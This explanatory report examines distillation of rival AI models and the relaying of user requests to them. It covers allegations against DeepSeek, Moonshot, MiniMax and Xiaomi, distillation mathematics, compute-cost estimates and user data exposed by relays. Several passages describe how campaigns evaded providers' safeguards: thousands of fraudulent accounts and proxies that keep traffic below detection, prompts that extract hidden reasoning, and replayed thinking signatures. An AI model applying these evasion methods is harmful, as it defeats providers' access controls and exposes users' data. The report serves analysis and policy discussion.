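# Using a rival's AI models and servers as a shortcut, and what it means for rules on cloud access

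## What does it mean to use a rival's AI infrastructure as a shortcut?

Piggybacking means using a competitor's AI models, and the computing behind them, in place of one's own. A company can train its own model on the competitor's answers or pass those answers to its users under its own name. Either way, it avoids work it would otherwise do itself and uses servers that the competitor pays for.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has called attention to the practice since early 2025, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made detailed accusations in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected Claude's answers on an industrial scale. In September, US intelligence, cybersecurity and law-enforcement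 agencies named six companies in an advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), and described the practice as the core of those companies' AI development. Chinese officials have defended training on another model's answers as a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of November 2026. All of these parties have a stake in the matter.

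### Training and inference

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in enormous amounts of text, including much of the public internet. In post-training, developers refine the model, for example by training it to imitate good solutions, or by giving it hard problems and rewarding successful attempts. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests.

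Most outside software reaches a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another and receive replies. A request to a model arrives as text, which the provider's system splits into tokens. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* defines tokens as the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one.

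The chips then work in two stages. They first process the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generate the answer one token at a time, with each new token depending on all the tokens before it. IBM's *What is LLM inference?* describes how the system keeps intermediate results in memory during the second stage so that the chips don't have to recompute them for every token. According to *What is Inference?*, by the newsletter writer theaiengineer, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes one pass through the model, while a three-sentence answer of about sixty tokens takes about sixty. Providers therefore charge more for output than for input.

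The provider also has to queue requests for those chips, group them into batches, spread them over many copies of the model, and add capacity when traffic rises. Modular, which publishes a handbook on the subject, calls this work serving. The caller does none of it and sees only the reply.

### What the price per token covers

Many of Anthropic's customers pay by the token, though individuals can also take a fixed monthly subscription. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion, or about 15 cents of each dollar, on serving customers. Those figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. The outlet estimates that computing for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude cost at least another $5.93 billion.

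Anthropic has to pay for research and training before a new model earns anything, and it recovers that money, if at all, from the margin on all its customers' requests. It still made an operating loss of $693 million over those six months, Hindustan Times reports, although it made its first operating profit in the second quarter. Each customer therefore contributes to development, but only in proportion to its use. If a rival bought $1 million of answers at the average margin, about $150,000 would cover serving costs and $850,000 would be left for everything else, including sales commissions and marketing. In return, the rival could use a model from a company that spends billions every half-year on training and research.

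A provider is glad to sell the same access to ordinary customers, but a rival may use the answers to build a substitute, and the price per token does not include the sales that the provider then loses. CNAS judges that this loss outweighs what the provider earns from the requests. Anthropic also states in its filing that demand exceeds the computing it has available, which means that a rival's requests take up chips that could have served someone else. A caller who uses a stolen card or a stolen API key (the code that identifies a paying account) pays nothing.

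### Three kinds of access

Compute rental gives the customer the most control. The seller supplies chips or whole servers, along with the building, power and network they need. The customer installs its own software and decides which model to train or run. US rules call this infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. Anthropic itself rents compute this way on a very large scale. Tom's Hardware lists its commitments as at least $114.5 billion to Google, running to July 2033, and at least $110 billion to Amazon, running to April 2036.

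In a hosted model service, a cloud provider runs another company's model and uses it to answer customers' requests, so customers don't need a model of their own. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for instance, offers Claude through its Bedrock service. The customer picks the model, writes the prompts and builds a product around the answers, while AWS supplies the chips, the serving software and the account. CNAS points out that these requests go to AWS rather than Anthropic, and AWS promises customers not to share their prompts or the answers with the model's developer.

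When a customer uses a model provider's own API, the company that developed the model also runs it and supplies everything needed to do so, even if it rents some of the chips from another company. The customer controls what it sends and what it does with the reply, but very little else. The provider can also see the prompts, the account that sent them and the pattern of requests over time.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft fill several of these roles. They sell computing to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times. For rules on cloud access, the main difference is whether customers rent chips, for which they must bring or build a model, or get answers from a finished model through Bedrock or Anthropic's API. Customers who use a finished model never control a chip, so a rule that covers only chip rental may not apply to them.

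### The two forms of piggybacking

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a student can learn from a teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgments about which answers are better. The Straits Times describes a small example from 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples for further training a model from Alibaba. They could then reuse the examples without going back to o1. Distillation is piggybacking only when the teacher belongs to a competitor. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller and cheaper ones, which Anthropic describes as routine.

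Relaying means passing a user's request to another company's model and presenting the answer as one's own. The relaying company saves on inference because the competitor's chips generate the answer, and users may also think the company has a better model than it does. In its September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed some of their users' requests to Claude and also collected exchanges for training. If so, a single request both answered a user and supplied training data. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

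### What piggybacking is not

CNAS lists distillation, along with chip smuggling, remote use of foreign hardware and industrial espionage, as a way Chinese developers try to get around US export controls on advanced chips. These methods give a company different things.

Piggybacking on a rival's AI model means collecting its outputs without taking its weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on any suitable chips for as long as they like, and the developer cannot switch it off. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, dated 30 September 2026, OpenAI says the campaign's operators manipulated their exchanges with the model until it reproduced reasoning that OpenAI keeps hidden, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. According to The Straits Times, training on such outputs cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The provider can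 also cut off the supply by closing the accounts, although the operators keep what they have already gathered.

Smuggled chips give a company more computing power, but it still has to develop a model to run on them. The same is true of chips rented legally, even from a competitor. Anthropic's contract with Google provides computing power but not answers from Google's models, so it is not piggybacking, even though Anthropic depends on a rival for servers.

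A company may do several of these things at once. A lab that has gathered millions of answers needs chips to train a model on those answers, and it may own, rent or smuggle the chips.

### Shortcuts with and without permission

A company takes a shortcut when it relies on a rival's research and computing instead of its own. Whether it had permission is a separate question that depends on contracts, licences and how it got access. The two questions are easy to confuse, and four cases help to distinguish them.

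Suppose a small firm builds a legal-research assistant on Claude, pays Anthropic for the tokens and tells its customers which model they are using. The firm has taken a shortcut, because it sells the abilities of a model it did not develop. But it has permission, and it is not relaying, because its customers know where the answers come from. Even a competitor can do this openly, as Amazon does when it offers Claude by name. If the firm hid the source and presented the answers as the work of its own model, it would be relaying, even though the computation would be the same.

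A customer can also take a shortcut by using a distillation tool that the provider sells. OpenAI introduced one in October 2024, and CNAS describes such tools as a way for business customers to create custom versions of the provider's models. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's terms generally bar customers from using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and The Straits Times describes a similar restriction at Anthropic. A retailer that distills a small model to sort complaints isn't competing with the provider, but an AI lab could breach the agreement by using the same outputs to train a rival to the provider's model.

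The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download it and run it on chips they own or rent. If the licence allows training on the model's outputs, a lab that does so has permission. The lab still takes a shortcut, because it benefits from the research and training that went into the model, but the shortcut is smaller because the lab pays for the inference itself and doesn't use the original developer's servers. Permission varies from model to model. OpenRouter, an aggregator (a service that offers many providers' models through one API), lets customers limit their requests to models whose developers permit distillation, according to CNAS.

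NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Moonshot of distilling several models, including GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and GPT-5, whose weights OpenAI keeps to itself. A company can run GPT-oss-20b on its own machines without an OpenAI account. The agencies claim that Moonshot distilled it, but one would need to know how Moonshot accessed the model and what the licence allows to tell whether the distillation was unauthorised.

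False accounts are the clearest case. In its February post, Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its regional restrictions. Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China. If this is accurate, the companies took a shortcut without permission. They gained access by deception, which was a breach regardless of how they used Claude. They also trained competing models on the answers, which the terms would have restricted even if they had signed up under their own names. Anthropic says that it traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. It published totals and described its methods but did not release the underlying records, so outsiders cannot repeat the count.

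### Where unauthorised use begins

Unauthorised distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or relies on access gained by deception. Companies and agencies also use the terms "adversarial", "illicit" and "malicious" distillation, and their definitions differ. OpenAI counts any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help train or improve another. Anthropic reserves its term for covert campaigns on an industrial scale. CNAS requires both scale and unauthorised access, and includes only distillation that serves a foreign adversary or companies under an adversary's jurisdiction. An American start-up that broke Anthropic's terms by openly training a small competitor on Claude's answers would probably meet OpenAI's definition but would fall outside the other two. Totals from these sources are therefore not directly comparable, and a law would cover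 different companies depending on which definition it adopted.

Second-hand outputs are harder to classify. Anthropic says that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors, which got them from intermediaries that logged their users' traffic. A buyer of transcripts doesn't need an account and may have no agreement with Anthropic to break, but it still gets much the same shortcut as if it had queried Claude itself. A definition based on access does not settle whether the buyer is legally responsible for the intermediary's breach.

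A breach of terms does not amount to a crime. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, and IBTimes UK describes the allegations against DeepSeek and Moonshot over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model as mainly about service agreements and not backed by court findings. US officials say that some campaigns cross into theft of intellectual property. Chinese developers also seem unsure of the boundary. One person told Reuters that the developers have asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins.

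## How does training on a rival's outputs save computing and research?

A Chinese team can pay for one expensive query to an American model and reuse the answer to train its own system. An anonymous former Alibaba engineer described this advantage to Reuters, according to Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026). The savings depend on what the answer contains and what it would have cost to produce an equally good one at home.

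### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The method is older than chatbots. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to shrink models that were too slow and expensive to offer to many users. Their models gave a probability to every possible class, such as each of the ten handwritten digits, whereas ordinary training uses only the correct label.

Hinton and colleagues realised that the probabilities of the wrong answers are useful too. A model may give a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but still many times its chance of being a carrot. A student model that learns these ratios learns which things resemble each other, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone.

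The model first computes a score zᵢ for each class i. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all the classes, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature "softens" the probabilities, which means it moves them closer together. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 3 and −2. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.9%, 0.09% and 0.0006%, and the two small ones hardly affect training. At T = 5 they become about 75%, 18% and 7%, and the student can learn from all three.

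To train the student, the developer runs an example through the teacher at a high temperature and records its probabilities pᵢ. The student processes the same example at the same temperature and produces its own probabilities qᵢ. The developer then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the cross-entropy:

−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

This quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the developer also knows the correct labels, it can add a second term that gets smaller as the student gives those labels higher probability. Softening shrinks the adjustments that the first term makes to the student by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the first term by T² to keep the two in balance. Once trained, the student runs at T = 1.

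"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that a large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits, while a smaller one made 146. The smaller network (the student) made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the softened probabilities of the large one (the teacher). In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after they corrected a single number that had made it too reluctant to answer "3". Because the teacher's probabilities add so much information to each example, a student can often learn from much less data than its teacher needed.

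### Learning from text alone

Customers of a commercial language model generally receive text but not the probabilities behind it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out distillation in the original sense. He describes today's practice as training on synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated. Lambert's institute trains its open models partly on other models' outputs, so he has a stake in how people judge the practice.

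With text alone, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. The developer adjusts the student's weights to reduce the negative log-probability of that answer:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the teacher's earlier tokens.

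Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the teacher's answer has three tokens: "It", "is" and "Paris". Before training, the student gives "It" a probability of 0.5, "is" a probability of 0.8 once it has read "It", and "Paris" a probability of 0.1 once it has read "It is". With natural logarithms, the loss is:

L = −log 0.5 − log 0.8 − log 0.1 ≈ 0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303 = 3.219

"Paris" accounts for more than 70% of the total, so training mostly raises the probability of that word. If the three probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the loss falls to about 0.973.

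This is the same cross-entropy that Hinton and colleagues used, except that the token the teacher wrote now gets a probability of 1 and every other token gets 0. The student learns that the answer was "Paris" but not whether the teacher gave "Lyon" a higher probability than "carrot". A developer could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly, but a token with one chance in a million would appear about once in a million answers. One practical advantage of text is that any student can learn from it, even one that splits words into different tokens than the teacher does.

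The student model also picks up habits unrelated to skill. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert, posting as natolambert, gives this as the reason some Chinese models say they are Claude.

### Four uses of a rival's model

CNAS identifies four ways to use a rival's model in training: generating synthetic data, extracting reasoning traces, cleaning data and grading answers. The first three produce data that can be used in pre-training or in supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate examples. Grades are used in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards successful attempts.

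A developer can generate synthetic data by sending a rival's model many prompts and filtering the answers, then train its own model on what is left. This saves the work of human experts who would otherwise write the solutions. It also saves the computing that the developer's own model would need to write them, probably less well. Infobae describes an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce material in languages other than Chinese. They corrected and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents.

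A rival's model can also write the questions. Anthropic says some of the traffic it detected was meant to produce tens of thousands of distinct tasks for reinforcement learning. According to natolambert, good prompts are often the hardest part of a fine-tuning dataset to obtain, so this could save a lot of work. CNAS suggests that Chinese labs may rely on rivals' models partly because China has fewer companies that sell expert-written data and training tasks. It infers this from the state of the industry rather than from direct measurement.

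Training on a rival's reasoning traces replaces trial and error. A trace shows the steps that lead to an answer, and the model being trained learns from every token of it. A 5,000-token trace therefore adds 5,000 terms to the training loss, compared with ten for a ten-token answer alone. Suppose each attempt at a problem takes 10,000 tokens. A developer whose weak model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would have to generate about 10 million tokens to get one good solution, while a stronger model that succeeds half the time would need about 20,000.

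Many providers hide reasoning traces to keep competitors from training on them. Anthropic says DeepSeek nonetheless used Claude to produce written reasoning on a large scale, and that Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. A reconstructed trace may differ from the model's actual reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

Data cleaning means using a model to remove duplicates, errors and poor writing from a training set. It replaces human reviewers and the developer's own computing. Lambert considers most distillation of this kind harmless. He writes in Interconnects that a developer uses many tokens to refine existing data into a small amount of high-quality text. Many models can do this work, although one is usually best, so losing access to a particular rival would matter less for data cleaning than for reasoning traces.

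A rival's model can also influence a new model indirectly, through data cleaning. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert describes a developer that uses a GPT model to generate initial examples, then trains a small model on them to convert PDFs into clean text. The small model converts a large collection of documents, and the developer trains a new model on the resulting text. Lambert asks whether the new model should be called distilled from GPT, and leaves the question open.

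Grading gives the student a score instead of text to imitate, and the training software uses that score to select which of the student's own attempts to reinforce. CNAS points out that checking a simple sum is easy, but judging whether a whole codebase has been converted to another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable model. For such tasks, a rival's model can replace human graders or spare a developer the work of building an equally good grader. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics (lists of criteria).

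Lambert doubts that this helped much. He argues that DeepSeek had spread its access over too many accounts to run a live training process through them. Writing as natolambert, he adds that such grades are unreliable and that the strongest models cost too much for the purpose. Anthropic counted about 150,000 exchanges for all of DeepSeek's purposes, which supports his doubt in DeepSeek's case. A training run that graded 8,000 attempts at each step would use up that many in fewer than 20 steps. DeepSeek could still have used the grades for a small experiment or to train its own grader.

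### The computing bill

Generating text takes about 2 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, per active parameter per token, because the chip does one multiplication and one addition for each weight it uses. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only some of the total.

CNAS cites Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported contain 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges, so the total depends heavily on this assumption. He counted only Moonshot and MiniMax, but on the same assumption DeepSeek would add only about 1%.

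Anthropic does not publish Claude's number of active parameters either. If it is 100 billion, the computing comes to:

2 × (100 billion) × (150 billion) = 3 × 10²² FLOP

2 × (100 billion) × (400 billion) = 8 × 10²² FLOP

The figures would halve with 50 billion active parameters and triple with 300 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating all the text in the 16 million exchanges would have taken about 1% to 2% of that.

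Denain and Wu (2026) give a formula for converting FLOP into money in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They assume an Nvidia H800 chip, which can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 10% of that speed, a plausible rate for generating text, the exchanges would take roughly 84,000 to 225,000 chip-hours and cost between $130,000 and $670,000.

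Buying the same tokens costs much more. The programmer Simon Willison lists the price of Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, 150 billion tokens cost $1.2 million if all are input and $6 million if all are output. For 400 billion tokens, the range is $3.2 million to $16 million. The actual bill was probably different, since the campaigns used earlier models and some accounts may have received discounts or used stolen credentials.

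On these assumptions, the list price is about 5 to 50 times the cost of the raw computing, so a lab with spare chips and an equally good model would save money by generating the text itself. The rival's API is attractive to a lab that lacks the model, the chips or both. Lambert makes this argument in Interconnects about Chinese labs that have more money than they can spend on chips. For them, an API is one of the few ways to turn money into computing, and he thinks getting access to a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A lab can also pay for an API as it goes, while a large cluster requires a big commitment in advance.

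The sums are small for the provider. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, it spends $16 million in about three and a half hours.

The FLOP estimate could be too low or too high. It leaves out the extra work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the conversation. But a coding session often resends the same text at every turn, and a provider that stores its earlier calculations doesn't have to repeat them. The estimate also covers only the exchanges that Anthropic detected and reported.

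It also leaves out the computing needed for the student. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, three times as much as generating text, because it also requires calculating how to adjust the weights. A student with 30 billion active parameters would need about 2.7 × 10²² to 7.2 × 10²² FLOP to train once on all the tokens, nearly as much as the teacher used to generate them. In practice, a developer would discard many of the tokens but would also need computing to filter the rest and test different mixtures.

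The volume is large for fine-tuning, though less so than CNAS suggests. CNAS compares it with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates were used to fine-tune DeepSeek-R1, and says each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger. An equal split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. But the actual shares were far from equal. On Lambert's assumption, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contain 130 to 325 billion tokens, while DeepSeek's contain fewer than 4 billion. Lambert's institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens, and he considers ten times that amount very reasonable. MiniMax could therefore have collected enough to make a difference, while DeepSeek's share looks more like enough for an experiment.

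### Savings in research

Most of the potential saving from training on a rival's outputs is in research. Saving the computing needed to write those outputs would be worth little on its own.

Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the cost of their final training runs, which produce the models they release. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese developers. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A company that already knows what works could skip some of that work.

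MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, about $109 million of it on work other than final training runs. At Fable 5.2's list price, the tokens in its exchanges with Claude would cost between $1 million and $13 million. The accounts and the campaign may cover different periods, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the stakes. Even at $13 million, MiniMax would save money if the answers spared it an eighth of that other work.

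There is little evidence that followers have skipped experiments. If they have, final training runs should take up a larger share of their spending than at a leading company. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when Denain and Wu exclude the training of its Hailuo video models, though they note that this figure is too low because they could not also exclude the research behind Hailuo. They consider the evidence from three companies inconclusive.

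The saving may be limited, partly because an answer shows what a good result looks like but not how the rival trained a model to produce it. Lambert reports that researchers have often seen a teacher model's outputs make a student model worse. Writing as natolambert, he says that the teams behind Olmo and OpenThoughts, an open dataset of reasoning examples, had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller model is often a better teacher. A lab that distils therefore avoids some experiments but has to run others to find a suitable teacher and a good mixture of data.

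Training on a rival's outputs probably saves the most when a lab enters a field where it has little data. Lambert gives the example of CritPt, a test of physics problems on which American labs are far ahead. A lab could collect problems, get solutions from a leading model and fine-tune its own model on those solutions. Its model would then be capable enough to start learning by trial and error.

### Work that remains

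Fine-tuning works only on a model that already has broad knowledge and can use language. A developer that builds such a model itself must pre-train it on its own or rented chips, even if it mixes a rival's text into the pre-training data. The developer can skip this step by starting from an open-weight model that another company has paid to pre-train, as the Shanghai researchers did when they trained Alibaba's Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1.

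The developer also has to run reinforcement learning itself. Suppose the student tries a problem 16 times and succeeds three times. Training makes those three attempts more likely and the other 13 less likely, so the student learns to correct its own mistakes. A rival's solution may contain steps the student would never have tried, and it does not show where the student's attempts went wrong. Lambert points out in Interconnects that generating these attempts accounts for most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and that another model's attempts cannot replace them.

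Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training. Lambert lists the steps for GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026: a base model, supervised fine-tuning, and then three rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general use. A rival's answers would mainly help with the fine-tuning. Lambert concludes that distillation matters less than it did when fine-tuning accounted for most of the improvement over the base model. Epoch AI also expects that labs with little computing power will have to do their own reinforcement learning, but it guesses, with low confidence, that distillation still lets them use several times less computing overall.

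Some labs now combine the two methods in what they call on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives a probability for each token the student wrote. This corrects the student's own mistakes in much more detail than a single reward can. But like the 2015 method, it requires the teacher's probabilities. A lab can get them from its own models or from open-weight ones, but not from a rival's API that returns only text.

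Finally, the developer still needs computing to serve its users. Distillation mainly reduces computing for research and development, which Epoch AI counts separately in its breakdown of spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. Each request to the finished student takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, on chips that the developer must own or rent. A smaller student needs less computing per token but retains less of the teacher's ability. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of skills.

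## What happens when a company passes its users' requests to a rival's model?

A company that distils a rival's model still has to serve its own users, but one that relays their requests to the rival leaves that work to the rival too. Anthropic's September 2026 accusation against Moonshot and DeepSeek rests on records it has not published.

### The path of a request

Suppose a programmer asks Kimi, Moonshot's model, to find a bug. She uses a coding harness, a program that lets a model read files and run commands on her computer. The harness sends Moonshot a single request containing her question, the relevant files and the earlier conversation.

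Moonshot's chips would normally run Kimi on this request. In a relay, Moonshot's software forwards it to a rival's model instead, and Moonshot has to choose which requests to forward. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that identified certain harnesses, including Anthropic's own Claude Code and a rival tool called OpenCode. It tagged the people using them and relayed the requests of selected users to Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable model lines. This kind of filter picks out real programming work, giving the company tasks with real files and mistakes that it would otherwise have to invent or buy for training.

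To pass the request on, Moonshot next needs an account with Anthropic, which doesn't sell access in China. Anthropic says Moonshot used a proxy service, which holds many accounts and sends other people's traffic through them. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Claude processes the prompt on chips that Anthropic pays for, and the answer goes back through the proxy to Moonshot, which shows it to the programmer as Kimi's. If Claude is better at the task, she gets a better answer and believes it came from Kimi.

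Moonshot can also save a copy of each conversation. The copy contains the task, Claude's answer and often a sign of whether the answer worked, such as a complaint from the programmer or a harness message showing that the tests now pass. A model developer would otherwise need a grader to check whether the answer worked.

The copy does not include Claude's full reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference to it, called a thinking signature, which Anthropic's API uses to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says Moonshot saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text, and that DeepSeek used the same method. One relayed request can thus lead to further exchanges that don't involve the user.

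### How many chips does relaying free?

The saving in chips is probably small. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 relayed requests from Moonshot in ten days. On Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they contain 3 billion to 7.5 billion tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, so answering the requests with a model of that size would take:

2 × (32 billion) × (3 billion) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP

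2 × (32 billion) × (7.5 billion) = 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

An Nvidia H800 running at 10% of its top speed would need about 540 to 1,350 hours for this. Two to six such chips could do it in the ten days, although a model this large has to be spread over more chips to fit in memory. Renting that much chip time would cost roughly $800 to $4,000. Buying the tokens at $5 per million, which is less than Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, would cost $15,000 to $37,500.

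Relaying at list price would therefore lose money if saving chips were the only benefit. It makes sense if the company gets accounts for much less, for instance by using stolen cards, or if the better answers and the transcripts are worth the difference. It could also help for a few hours when demand exceeds the company's capacity. The token count is the weakest part of this estimate, but even ten times as many tokens would occupy only a few dozen chips.

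### The allegations against Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi

Anthropic says Moonshot spread its 300,000 requests over 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of 56 requests per account, or fewer than six a day, so no account had to send enough requests to stand out. The vast majority of the requests went to Opus, and Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, and describes the ten days as one instance of relaying. It doesn't say what share of the total was relayed. If Moonshot had relayed at the same rate for all three months, it would have passed on about 2.8 million requests, or 12% of the total.

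There is no figure for how many requests DeepSeek relayed. Anthropic attributes over 12.1 million exchanges to the company over 14 days in July, under the heading of distillation attacks. That total covers the whole campaign Anthropic linked to DeepSeek, which included extracting reasoning traces as well as relaying requests from selected users. The relayed share could be most of the total or a small part of it. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* states that DeepSeek "rerouted" all 12.1 million exchanges, but Anthropic's report does not support that.

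Anthropic says Xiaomi saved conversations between users and its own MiMo models, then replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi served Claude's answers to those users, so this is distillation with users' data rather than relaying. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts during 20 days in March and April.

Besides answering the saved questions for Xiaomi, Claude reconstructed the programming environments in which the conversations had taken place, turned long exchanges into cleaner ones, wrote both sides of new conversations, and judged answers. Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free, and then extended the offer, partly to collect such conversations from developers abroad. Its evidence is that most of the traffic to Claude began as the free period was ending. The timing fits, but a free trial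 is also a common way to launch a model, and a company improving its next model would naturally start with the sessions it had just collected.

Press reports differ on which Chinese labs Anthropic accused of relaying customers' requests. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, writes that Anthropic accused all seven Chinese labs in its report. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) names only Moonshot and DeepSeek, which matches Anthropic's text.

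### How the companies and Beijing responded

Moonshot declined to comment when the report came out, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request for comment that reached them outside business hours. Twelve days later, Stan found that neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation, but that does not settle whether it relayed requests, since a company could do so without training on the answers.

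China's Commerce Ministry had said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis", NDTV Profit reports. The Foreign Ministry also rejected distillation claims on 10 September, the day Anthropic published. But Bai (2026), in *La Cina indaga su DeepSeek e Moonshot*, points out that the Foreign Ministry was responding to the US agencies' advisory from the day before. Neither ministry addressed the claim that Chinese users' requests had gone to an American company.

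China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter. Stan writes that the regulator summoned all seven companies, then focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. It can order a product off the market without going to court. By 22 September it had not decided on a penalty, and Stan's outlet had not independently verified the story.

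The investigation could produce new evidence, because the regulator can question engineers and demand the companies' own routing records, which Anthropic has never had. The fact that it was opened doesn't confirm Anthropic's account, since a regulator would want to look into such a claim whether or not it was true. The investigation also gives both companies a reason to stay silent even if they have a good answer, so their silence is weak evidence either way.

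### What users exposed without knowing it

Users of Kimi and DeepSeek had decided to trust a Chinese company with their material. A relay also gave it to an American one, and to the proxy service in between. Anthropic lists several cases:

- A user whom Anthropic considers probably affiliated with China's military uploaded surveillance footage of one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities.
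- An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working credentials from several major companies.
- A technology company's employee submitted the full specifications, organisation and goals of its flagship AI programme.
- An IT operator handling data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry exposed working credentials for a government database.
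- Engineers working for a Chinese police bureau submitted a tool that compares people's movements with police records by national ID number.

The first two were using Kimi and the others DeepSeek. Anthropic could describe these cases because it could read the requests. Whatever its motives for publishing them, the cases illustrate the risk to users, because a foreign company's investigators examined their work and wrote about it. Anyone whose password passed through a relay would have to change it, but wouldn't know to do so until they learned of the relay.

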